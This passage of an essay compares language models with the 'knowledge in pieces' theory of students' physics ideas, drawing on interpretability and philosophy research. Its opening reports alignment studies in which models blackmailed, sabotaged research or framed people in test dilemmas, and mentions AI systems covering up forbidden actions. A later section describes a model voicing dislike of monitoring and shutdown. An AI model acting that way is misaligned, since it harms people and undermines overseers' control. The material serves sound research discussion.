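If a general principle guides a model's behaviour, teaching the principle should change what the model does in situations the training never covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic, which develops Claude, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

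They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also discussed the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. The AI did the right thing in both sets, so examples of good behaviour were not enough by themselves.

In a third set of examples, which was less like the test, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. Although the model never had to act in these conversations, training on them improved its behaviour in the fictional dilemmas as much as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. The model also did better on a broader set of automated safety tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus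 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Similarly, a student may have learned the right answer to the coin question but not to the golf ball question. diSessa and Sherin would say that the student's concept has limited span.

These results don't prove that the reasons made the difference. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, nearly as high as without the training. The original advice presumably contained reasons too, so their quality, or something else about the rewritten advice, must also have mattered.

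*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that broad principles can affect what a model learns from particular examples. The researchers trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models that saw identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. In framework theory, children similarly interpret the same science lesson through what they already presuppose.

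Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that the principles did not carry over to every context. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model then relied more on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. After training on documents about the constitution, the model's answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" still differed, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. This resembles the splits McCaskey and colleagues found on the FCI, but the students had reason to treat the scientist as somebody else.

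Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a less hopeful summary of the work at Anthropic. He wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make models act as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues had found both kinds of result. Their successes came mainly from fictional dilemmas and automated tests, while Lindsey wrote after Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests could not rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

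## What inside a model could play the part of a small idea?

Different processes can produce the same words, so a model's replies alone can't show whether two wrong answers come from one small idea. But researchers can also record and change the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer and see how this affects the answer, which nobody can do with a student. To play the part of a p-prim, something inside the model would have to be small, contribute to answers on many subjects, and be activated by surface features of the prompt.

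### How one added word changes the next word

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer updates the list. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then work on each token separately. A neuron becomes active when the token's list contains a certain pattern, and it then adds to the numbers in the list. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to score each possible next token.

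An attention head gives each token in the text a score that determines how much the token contributes. The token's weight is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the tokens, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose a model with one head has to continue "The force on the ball as it rises comes from the", and the only candidates are "Earth" and "hand". Someone then adds "thrown" before "ball". The table uses invented numbers and omits the other words.

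| Word | Score | Weight without "thrown" | Weight with "thrown" | Adds to "Earth" | Adds to "hand" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | 0 | 50% | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| rises | 0 | 50% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| thrown | 1.1 | | 60% | 0 | 3 |

Without "thrown", the score for "Earth" is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and the score for "hand" is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. At a temperature of 1, this makes "Earth" 73% likely. With "thrown", the scores are 0.6 and 2.0, and "Earth" is only 20% likely. Gravity is still the only force on the ball, but adding "thrown" reduces the weight on the other words and adds an association with hands.

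A token's score depends on how well it matches the token that the head is updating, so the word "thrown" could get a large weight in a question about forces and a small one in a question about the ball's colour. Attention is therefore a plausible way for context to cue an idea, although a real model combines the results of many heads and neurons.

Some researchers describe human reading in a similar way. In cue-based retrieval theory, a word brings back similar items from memory, sometimes the wrong ones. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave ten models short Dutch texts from reading experiments. In one, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "again" makes no sense, because she had not eaten an apple before. Yet the models gave "apple" a higher probability than when the earlier text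 mentioned only pears. A matching word of this kind also helps people read on faster, but people and models could still produce these similar results through different processes.

### Words that become likelier because they are in the prompt

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a language model becomes more likely to produce a word once it has appeared in the prompt, even if the word is irrelevant, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They tested five models by putting a sentence or a single random word before a factual question. For example, putting "Promotion" before a question about the colour of a mango's flesh made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such words usually started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

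Meaning also had an effect. For a question about which continent Greece is in, the false sentence "Japan is in Africa" raised the score for "Africa" by more than the true sentence "Japan is in Asia" raised the score for "Asia".

Niu and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They gave each head an on-off switch and used a program to search for a small set whose removal made the right answer more likely relative to the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, the program found 36 heads. On questions not used in the search, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th among all possible tokens when the prompt didn't mention it, and about 38th when it did. With the 36 heads off, it ranked about 1,290th even when the prompt mentioned it. The right capital ranked first throughout, so entrainment made a wrong answer more likely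 here but not the top choice.

The heads do more than copy words from the prompt. After the sentence "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", the model ranked Berlin second and Moscow fourth as the capital of Nigeria, although the prompt didn't contain the word "Berlin". Switching the heads off dropped the two cities to 53rd and 68th. The model remained good at other tasks, such as correcting spelling and translating words, and its accuracy on them fell by at most 3 percentage points.

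Niu and colleagues concluded that each kind of question has its own set of heads, because the search found different heads for different kinds. Zheng and Shi (2026) revised this conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They ran separate searches on the same model for 19 kinds of question, such as those about capitals, colours and the parts of objects, and also searched on a mixture of all 19. The 80 heads from the mixture worked slightly better on average than the sets for single kinds of question, and 75 of them also appeared in at least one of those sets. Heads that rarely came up in the separate searches had almost no effect. Two other models gave similar results.

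Switching off the shared heads more than cancelled the distraction. On average, the model then favoured the right answer more strongly than it had with no distracting sentence. The heads must therefore also have another effect, and Zheng and Shi say that removing them doesn't reveal the steps by which a model chooses between two answers.

Liu and Chu (2026) studied 26 models in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* and found that whole sentences, even false ones, also become more likely. The effect was weaker in larger models, so it may matter less in the strongest current ones.

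These few heads affect many kinds of question and respond to something as superficial as the presence of a word. But they have no content of their own, since they can promote "Tokyo" or "Promotion" equally well. They seem to be part of the mechanism that cues ideas in a model, so we would have to look elsewhere for the ideas themselves.

### Many narrow rules, or one way to add?

A model could do arithmetic with a single rule or with many small ones. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four models answer questions such as 226 − 68. They found many neurons that each responded to a narrow pattern. One was active when the result was between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when the first number was even. Each neuron raised the score of the right answer, 158, only a little, but together they made it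 the top choice. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce right answers, and 91% of these neurons fitted a pattern that the researchers could name. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on questions that fitted the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other questions fell by less. So the model used these neurons mainly on questions that fitted their patterns.

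This looks very much like knowledge in pieces, but later studies describe something more unified. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a coiled line. They propose that the models add two numbers by a single procedure, similar to turning the hand of a clock.

The AI research company Goodfire found that a model can use one such procedure for several subjects. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a group of neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B that adds numbers, days and months. To find the month six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. It represents each number by its positions on several circles, which give the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 8 + 6, the remainders of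 the sum are 0, 4, 4 and 14, which together identify 14. When the researchers changed the positions on the circles, the model named a different month. But the researchers had to make the signals many times stronger than normal, so they call their account "compelling, but incomplete".

The two descriptions may be compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers looks like a narrow rule on its own, but it could also be the part of an addition procedure that handles remainders after division by 2. A coordination class is likewise one concept made up of many strategies. So we can't tell whether a model has a general rule from how narrow its neurons are.

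Some of a model's procedures are clearly not general, though. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, studied models' errors in addition. A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to predict whether there will be a carry, and these models looked only one digit ahead. In 147 + 153, the tens add up to 9, which produces a carry only if the units carry 1, as they do here. The shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails when there are more numbers to add. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) lists several such accounts and concludes that nobody has yet unified them.

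A general procedure helps a model only if the question activates it. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations written as equations, word problems and computer code, and found a small set of neurons that contributed to all three. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction.

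Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model has one set of neurons for all three formats but sometimes fails to activate it properly. That would make the model like M, who understood the principle about coins but couldn't see that it applied to the spinner. However, the researchers copied activity from the later layers, where the answer can already be extracted with a simple formula. They may have given the model the finished answer rather than repaired its calculation.

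### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions also learns the law that governs their motion. They trained a transformer only on planets' positions, taken from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

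They then trained the network a little further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. If the network already used something like Newton's law of gravitation, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

They also trained it on forces in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. For comparison, the researchers gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's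 predictions in all five samples.

A program that has to fit a formula to bad predictions will produce something strange, so we shouldn't take the five strange formulas as laws that the network follows. In a test without this problem, Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small invented tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states of a solar system, and different answers for similar states.

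They also ran a small test with three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path with 10 values of the force and had to fill in the other 440, but the prompt didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models' training text certainly included Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

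A later study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the orbit network lacked Newton's law partly because of how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. They had divided space into 7,000 steps in each direction and made each step a separate token, so the network began with no information about which steps were neighbours. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and varied how many past positions the network could use.

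They examined their networks with probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's activations to see whether they can read some quantity from them. A score of 1 means that they can read it perfectly. When a network could use only the last two positions, the probe for force scored 0.999, but the probes for the shape of the orbit scored only about 0.9. When a network could use 100 positions, the probes scored 0.998 for the shape and about 0.9 for force. The second kind of network seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's whole path and continue it, as Kepler might have done before Newton. It also made more accurate predictions.

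A network can fail a test for Newton's law and still have more than fragments, because an ellipse is a coherent way to describe an orbit. DiSessa's warning about measuring students' ideas against Newton's also applies to networks.

But the probes don't show that the networks use either description. A probe shows only that information is present, and even the weaker scores of about 0.9 mean that a good deal of information about the other description was there. A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, just as a student can have a formula in her notes and never look at it. To show that a network uses information, researchers have to intervene, as Niu and colleagues did by switching off heads, but an intervention covers only the prompts they try. To show that a network has a theory, they would need to find that it uses the same representation to answer many different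 kinds of question, including new ones.

### Does a model keep track of what is true?

A model might also have a single internal signal that marks statements as true, whatever they are about. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for one in Google's openly available model Gemma 3. They gave the model basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by "Yes" or "No". They fitted a probe that combined the model's activations into one number, high for factual answers and low for false ones. Researchers call such a combination a direction. The probe also worked on questions they had not used to fit it.

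The direction depended on context. When the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The probe may have only picked up which answer was expected, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new probe that had to give the right result both with and without the opposite-day text.

This improved direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras, which are supposed to be centres of energy in the body, and finally called itself a god. The researchers placed this conversation in Gemma's context window rather than having it with the model. Before the conversation, the direction separated true from false answers about chakras. Afterwards, the false answers scored as more factual than the true ones, while the scores for basic science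 hardly changed. The model's own answers followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 78% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The direction switched depending on which copy was speaking. It changed much less after a science-fiction story, even one about a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues think the conversation had cued the model to play a role, and that its knowledge had not really changed. The reversals were strongest in the largest of the three Gemma models they tested, and the smallest showed little change.

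Lampinen and colleagues cite the explanation that such directions arise because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, the direction may partly mark whether a statement fits the surrounding text. That would help explain why a conversation full of claims about chakras could reverse the direction for that subject alone.

We don't know whether the model uses this direction to choose its answers, because the researchers measured it after the "Yes" or "No" was in the text. In separate experiments, they changed the activations before the model answered, and the same change could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. So even a signal that works across many subjects isn't a fixed record of what the model believes.

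### What would count as a p-prim in a model?

Suppose researchers wanted to find out whether a model contains the idea that more effort gives more result. They could start with prompts where the idea is right, such as one about pushing a trolley harder, and look for a direction or a small group of neurons that becomes active. They would have good reason to call it a p-prim if:

- it also became active for a pupil who studies longer, and for the truck that hits a small car, where it leads to the wrong answer
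- its activity fell when they reworded the question about the truck to make its size less noticeable, without changing the physics
- reducing its activity made the model likelier to say that the two forces are equal, and increasing it had the opposite effect, while answers to unrelated questions stayed the same
- they had written down which features should activate it before they saw the results.

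Something inside a model that influenced its answers to every question about force in the same way, whatever the wording, would be more like part of a theory than a small idea, while something that worked only for trucks and cars might be no more than a memorised example.

The adding procedure that Goodfire found meets some of these conditions, because the model uses it in several subjects and changing it changes the answers. To resemble a p-prim, it would also have to become active where adding is a mistake. For example, if you mix two jugs of water at 20°C, the mixture is at 20°C, but a procedure triggered by the two numbers would give 40°C.

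The same experiment could separate cuing priority from reliability priority. Researchers would measure the activity right after the model reads the question, and again after it has written some of its reasoning. An idea like J's first thought about the pulley should be strong in the first measurement and weak in the second.

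## Where does the comparison with students fail?

Even if researchers found something in a model that worked like a p-prim, the model would have acquired it very differently from a student. Girani (2026) examines such differences and similarities in *Large Language Models and Knowledge in Pieces as Epistemological Laboratories*, a physics master's thesis from the University of Bologna that compares language models with diSessa's theory one component at a time. The table outlines five of these comparisons.

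| | Students | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | p-prims, which come from physical experience | tokens, which get their meaning from the surrounding text |
| Selection | noticing which aspects of a situation matter | attention, which gives some tokens more weight than others |
| Learning | reorganising ideas they already have | adjusting weights to predict text |
| Systematicity | coherence that develops out of local ideas | coherence that develops out of regularities in text |
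| Error | a reasonable idea in the wrong context | a plausible continuation with no anchor in the world |

Girani argues that language models and students are alike only in function. A model's attention and a student's noticing both determine what matters in a given context, for example, but a student notices things as someone with a body and intentions. On this view, a model can give a correct explanation without understanding it as a student would, because understanding depends on experience of the world.

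The thesis is theoretical and contains no new data, so its comparisons still need testing. The first, between tokens and p-prims, seems badly matched, because students' explanations also consist of words and those words are not p-prims. A group of neurons that affects answers on many subjects would be a closer counterpart to a p-prim than a token is.

Girani also suggests that models make diSessa's theory more plausible, because they give coherent answers without an overall organising theory. At most, this shows that such a system is possible, and students may work differently. And some of a model's coherence may come from general procedures, such as the one Goodfire found for adding numbers, days and months.

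Girani's claim about errors is the most doubtful. Models sometimes make up facts, which researchers call hallucination. Girani says that these errors don't reveal a poorly coordinated resource, as a student's errors do, because a model has no resources that come from experience. But resources need not come from physical experience. The engineering students who expected two rolling balls to tie were misapplying something they had learned about balance in physics. Similarly, a model that looks only one digit ahead for a carry is using a shortcut that works for many sums but not all. Girani's description suits an invented reference better than a mistake like this.

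### Bodies and text

P-prims come from years of pushing, lifting and dropping things. A language model has no such experience and learns mostly from text, which includes Newton's laws, beginners' mistakes and decades of research papers about those mistakes. J had to put the two-force account together from smaller ideas, but a model could reproduce it whole. Girani adds that even models trained on images and sounds only process representations of the world, without acting in it or meeting any resistance from it.

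But people write about their experience, and Girani accepts that text therefore contains traces of that experience, including common intuitions. A model could pick up "more effort gives more result" from many descriptions of people trying harder. People also have similar ideas that depend little on bodily experience. DiSessa gives examples from mathematics, such as the idea that multiplication makes numbers bigger, which is false for multipliers below one. Another is that negative numbers can't apply to the real world, since it is hard to say what a negative cow would be. Children presumably get ideas like these from arithmetic lessons.

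Unfamiliar scenarios would help show whether a model has a general idea or has only copied an explanation. One p-prim on diSessa's list is that the shape of a situation determines the shape of what happens in it, so an orbit around a square planet should be square. Researchers could invent equally strange scenarios that nobody has written about. If the same idea affected a model's answers to them, the model could not be copying a finished explanation.

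Where an idea came from would still affect what cues it. J responded to the symmetry of a drawing, whereas GPT-4 seems to have responded to "solid sphere", a phrase from textbook problems. A list of the features that cue an idea in students is therefore a poor guide to what will cue it in a model, and researchers would have to find the model's cues separately.

### One author or many

J gave both accounts of the toss, so the conflict was within one person's thinking. A model, however, learns from text by a huge number of people who disagree with one another. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe a view on which a model is a simulator that can produce whatever character suits the prompt, from a knowledgeable doctor to a Shakespearean villain. If a model describes one force in reply to one prompt and two in reply to another, perhaps it is producing a different character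 in each reply.

If a model can speak as a different person in each conversation, it might be more like a whole class than like one student. In Bao and Redish's terms, it could be a divided class, in which each speaker is consistent, or a mixed class, in which every speaker switches between ideas. Researchers could find out which by asking several questions in each of many conversations and treating each conversation as a student. If the speaker changes between conversations, one that starts with a beginner's mistake about a tossed ball should also contain a beginner's mistakes about collisions and circular motion. If the answers instead come from small ideas, right and wrong answers should be mixed within conversations. The answers to the questions shouldn't follow from each other, because a model can also make its later answers fit its earlier ones.

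Some changes in a model's answers are hard to explain as a switch to a new speaker. When a user mentioned having had coffee, GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities for share prices became less coherent, though drinking coffee doesn't imply a distinctive view of the stock market. Playing a new speaker may also change a model less than it seems to. Beckmann and Butlin report a study by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models played historical figures convincingly, yet the models' internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. The narrow training that causes emergent misalignment changed these representations more.

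The difference in authorship doesn't explain every inconsistency, but it means researchers have to check whether two prompts brought out the same speaker before they count a model's two answers as a contradiction. An interviewer can usually assume that a student is speaking for herself, and can ask her if in doubt.

### Months of interviews

For months, J switched between two accounts of the toss. A model normally starts each conversation with no record of the others, unless the service gives it notes from them. So it may seem that nothing in a model could last as J's switching did.

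The weights last, however, and they make a model respond to a prompt as it does. DiSessa describes J's case as "the long-term stability of an instability", because the same shift of attention kept producing the same change in J's explanation. A model with fixed weights can be even more stable in this way. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer about the drone and the boat in 30 separate conversations, and it would probably do so again a year later with the same weights and settings.

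K's lasting change of mind is harder to match in a model. A model can also correct itself during a conversation, but the correction doesn't carry over to the next one. J's reflection after the interviews has no close match in a model either, because J remembered giving both accounts. A model can comment on an earlier conversation only if someone supplies a transcript, and it could comment on a stranger's transcript in the same way.

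Further training is closer to learning as diSessa describes it. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a model trained on insecure code must already have been able to say what an evil character would say about medicine, politics and dinner guests, because the code can't plausibly teach it that. The training makes such answers more likely. This looks like a change in the priority of existing patterns, although developers cause it by choosing new examples. K changed while answering questions, which normally leaves a model's weights unchanged.

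### Experts who fail easy questions

Knowledge in pieces began as a theory of how beginners understand physics. A strong language model can state Newton's laws, derive results from them and solve problems that most physics students can't, yet still get an easy question wrong. It seems more like an expert who makes odd slips than a beginner who relies on intuition.

People can also have knowledge that they fail to use. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) describes a friend who went upstairs to check email on a computer after a power cut turned off the television. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity. Similarly, the graduate students kept thinking about forces when energy would have solved the problem, and M understood large samples of coin tosses but not of spins.

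People can also do something well without being able to explain it correctly. Elga and Rayo (2019) point out in *Fragmentation and information access* that competent cyclists typically begin a right turn by steering left, but usually say the opposite when they explain how to ride. Robert Stalnaker imagined a chess player who plays shrewdly but can't put strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player gives others terrible advice while playing an excellent game himself. A language model is more likely to explain a principle correctly but fail to apply it, because its training text contains far more explanations of physics than practice at applying them to a particular boat or ramp.

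Inconsistent expertise is compatible with diSessa's theory as a whole, but it fits coordination classes better than p-prims. A model that knows a principle but can't apply it in some scenarios has a concept with limited span, which doesn't necessarily mean that an everyday intuition took the principle's place. Many of the failures on physics tests came from misreading pictures, which involves no ideas about physics.

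Models and students also differ in which questions are hard for them. Teachers can often guess from a student's answers which other questions she will find hard, because they have taught many students like her, but that experience helps less with a model. In the exams with AI-written problems, for example, how hard a version was for students correlated only weakly with how hard it was for models, although the groups of students may have been too small to show a stronger correlation.

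### Things a model was trained to say

Developers use post-training to make some replies more likely. Beckmann and Butlin note that Anthropic's post-training follows a constitution that describes a character with particular values. When a model says that it values honesty or has no political opinions, it may be like a call-centre worker reading from a script, in which case its answer would show little more than what the developers wanted.

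Schools also reward students for giving particular answers. After the lessons on force and motion, J could give the textbook account of the toss without giving up the other. The students who marked one FCI answer as their own and another as a scientist's had learned that the expected answer might differ from theirs.

Training a model to make a statement can also affect its other answers. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained a model on 600 short exchanges in which it claimed to be conscious. The model then also expressed dislike of monitoring and shutdown, and a desire for autonomy, so it had learned more than a scripted answer to one question. But this doesn't prove that the model believed it was conscious. Conscious machines in stories often express the same attitudes, and the training may have made the model more likely to answer like one of those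 characters.

When developers have trained a model to give a particular answer, that answer is poor evidence of anything more, however often the model repeats it. Indirect questions are more informative. For example, Slocum and colleagues learned more by asking for a bakery's maintenance budget than they could have by asking what temperature to bake a cake at.

### Whose belief is it?

Two answers are inconsistent only if one believer gave both. A student who contradicts herself is clearly one person, but philosophers disagree about what would count as the believer in a language model. The computer does not qualify because, as Beckmann and Butlin explain, successive replies in a conversation may come from servers in different states, and each server handles many conversations at once.

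The model itself is another candidate. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects it in favour of something tied to a single conversation. Chalmers calls this a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs", terms that leave open whether it has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin list three of Chalmers's objections to treating the model as the believer:

- it is an abstract mathematical function, which need not exist anywhere in the world
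- it doesn't change during a conversation
- it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it.

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) also deny that the model is the believer. They think interpretationism supports attributing beliefs to instances, because we can often predict what an instance does by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to achieve any goals in the prompt.

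Beckmann and Butlin defend the instance for a different reason, which is that a model stores activations for each token in a conversation and uses them when it processes later tokens. When asked for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." A representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would have the words but not the plan to end on "rabbit", and might choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a change of model brings a new mind, while Chalmers thinks one quasi-agent can continue through the whole thread.

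The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is any lasting believer. He argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a mind. Keeling and Street (2026) argue that the characters in conversations may have minds and beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored activations connect the steps far more richly than a transcript could, and that some of these activations, such as the plan to write "rabbit", work like mental states.

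Birch could answer that the same model can normally recompute these activations almost exactly from the transcript, so they may add nothing that the transcript and the weights don't already determine.

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates for the believer, both based on personas. They define a persona as a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant. The believer could be a persona within one conversation, or the same persona across all the model's conversations in which it appears. They cite a study by Lu and colleagues in which three models answered questions in 275 roles. In one model, just four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between the roles' average activations. But both views also require personas to have fairly clear boundaries, and the evidence for this is preliminary.

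Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B to study how a persona lasts from one reply to the next. They started with a conversation in which the model had gradually come to speak as a conscious being. When they asked it "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the stored activations for its earlier replies by about 15%, without changing the transcript, and it called itself a "language model" every time. The persona therefore seems to last at least partly because the model draws on activations from its earlier replies.

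Suppose a model says that one force acts on a ball in flight and then says that two do. The table shows what each view implies about the two answers.

| Believer | Separate conversations, same persona | One conversation, same persona | One conversation, new persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | contradicts itself | contradicts itself | contradicts itself |
| The instance | two believers disagree | contradicts itself | contradicts itself |
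| A persona in one conversation | two believers disagree | contradicts itself | two believers disagree |
| A persona across conversations | contradicts itself | contradicts itself | two believers disagree |

Some of the clearest results read differently depending on whether we treat the believer as the model or as an instance of it in a single conversation. Filbry and colleagues could often construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, from answers that a model gave in separate conversations, but rarely from answers in a single conversation. The Dutch books across conversations show that the model is incoherent if the model is the believer, but if each instance is a separate believer, they are no stranger than two tipsters quoting different odds.

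Assigning each reply to a different believer would remove every contradiction between replies, but we could then no longer predict one reply from another. To avoid this, Goldstein and Lederman require that we not divide the system too finely. Other divisions are possible, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites a list of six that includes the model's weights, its lineage and its character. Researchers can run a test without first settling which division is right, but they have to state which believer they are calling inconsistent.

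### Can a believer contradict itself?

Inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model lacks beliefs, because people can hold inconsistent beliefs. The philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Lewis concluded that his beliefs were fragmented. In a passage that Egan quotes, he wrote that the whole body of belief "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

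In Egan's retelling, Lewis pointed north according to one map when he was on the street and according to another when he was on the train. We can explain what he did in each place only if we know which map he was using there. Egan explains that it would therefore be misleading to say only that Lewis had inconsistent beliefs, since he didn't behave like someone who thought Princeton had an impossible geometry.

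Fragmentation also occurs outside street plans. Fischer, Allen and Engelhardt (2023) argue in *Fragmented and conflicted* that ordinary people hold conflicting conceptions of how vision works, and connect this with research on naive theories.

Elga and Rayo represent a fragmented mind with an access table, which lists what information a person can use in each kind of situation. In their example, Jack immediately replies "23-H" when someone asks where Beatrice Ogden lives, but can't name the person in apartment 23-H. An access table doesn't specify what in the brain causes this difference, so Elga and Rayo say it could describe very different creatures, such as the aliens in a *Star Wars* bar, in the same terms. This makes it useful for comparing a student with a language model. The table below includes J and the version of Llama 3.3 70B that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents about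 a false law of gravity.

| Respondent | Situation | Information in use |
|---|---|---|
| J | describing the whole toss | only gravity acts on the ball |
| J | explaining the peak of the toss | an upward force opposes gravity |
| Trained Llama | solving a physics problem | gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Trained Llama | finding mistakes in a text | the inverse-cube law is false |

Elga and Rayo think we should say that someone believes something only if the table predicts enough of what we expect from a person with that belief. By this standard, someone can fail a few times and still have the belief, but one good answer isn't enough. The trained Llama meets part of the standard for believing the inverse-cube law, much like the in-between cases that Eric Schwitzgebel describes.

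An access table can fit any behaviour if it has a separate row for every question, but then it only lists the answers. Elga and Rayo therefore want the rows to be narrow enough to capture as much of a person's behaviour as possible, but broad enough to give a systematic description. Egan likewise insists that some behaviour should count against attributing beliefs at all. J's two rows pass this test fairly well, because J kept giving the same account when asked about the peak. A row for prompts that mention a phone battery would not show why the battery matters or which other remarks would have the same effect.

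Probabilities raise the same problem. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) allow one state of mind to contain a different set of probabilities for each choice a person faces. If we treated each conversation in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment as a separate choice, any model could look coherent, because the researchers asked about each event in its own conversation and a single probability between 0% and 100% can't conflict with itself. To test coherence, we would have to group the conversations in advance and check whether the probabilities within each group are consistent.

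Lewis's fragments also differ from diSessa's pieces. Each of Lewis's maps was a consistent picture of part of a town, and he could have used it to find his way. A p-prim such as "things go in the direction you push them" is much smaller, and diSessa denies that it is a belief. A model that moves from one persona to another may resemble Lewis more than J.

So inconsistency does not by itself rule out belief, but Lewis's example gives no reason to think that models have beliefs. We had other grounds for thinking that Lewis had beliefs about Princeton, such as his ability to find his way around it. For models, those other grounds are part of what philosophers dispute.

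### Asking again before attributing a belief

DiSessa concluded from J and K that examiners can't rely on first answers to tell students apart. This applies equally to language models, because it doesn't depend on where an idea came from or whether the respondent has a body. Before saying a model believes that only gravity acts on a ball in flight, researchers can ask about a ball, a club and an arrow, using several wordings and repeating each one several times. They can check that the persona has stayed the same, and then try to predict the remaining answers from the first few.

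The method has one advantage with models, which is that researchers can rerun the same conversation with a different question. Each question to J could affect the answers that followed, so the interviewer never found out what J would have said if nobody had mentioned the peak of the toss. With a model, researchers can save the conversation just before that question, ask about the peak in one copy and the throw in another, and repeat both a hundred times.
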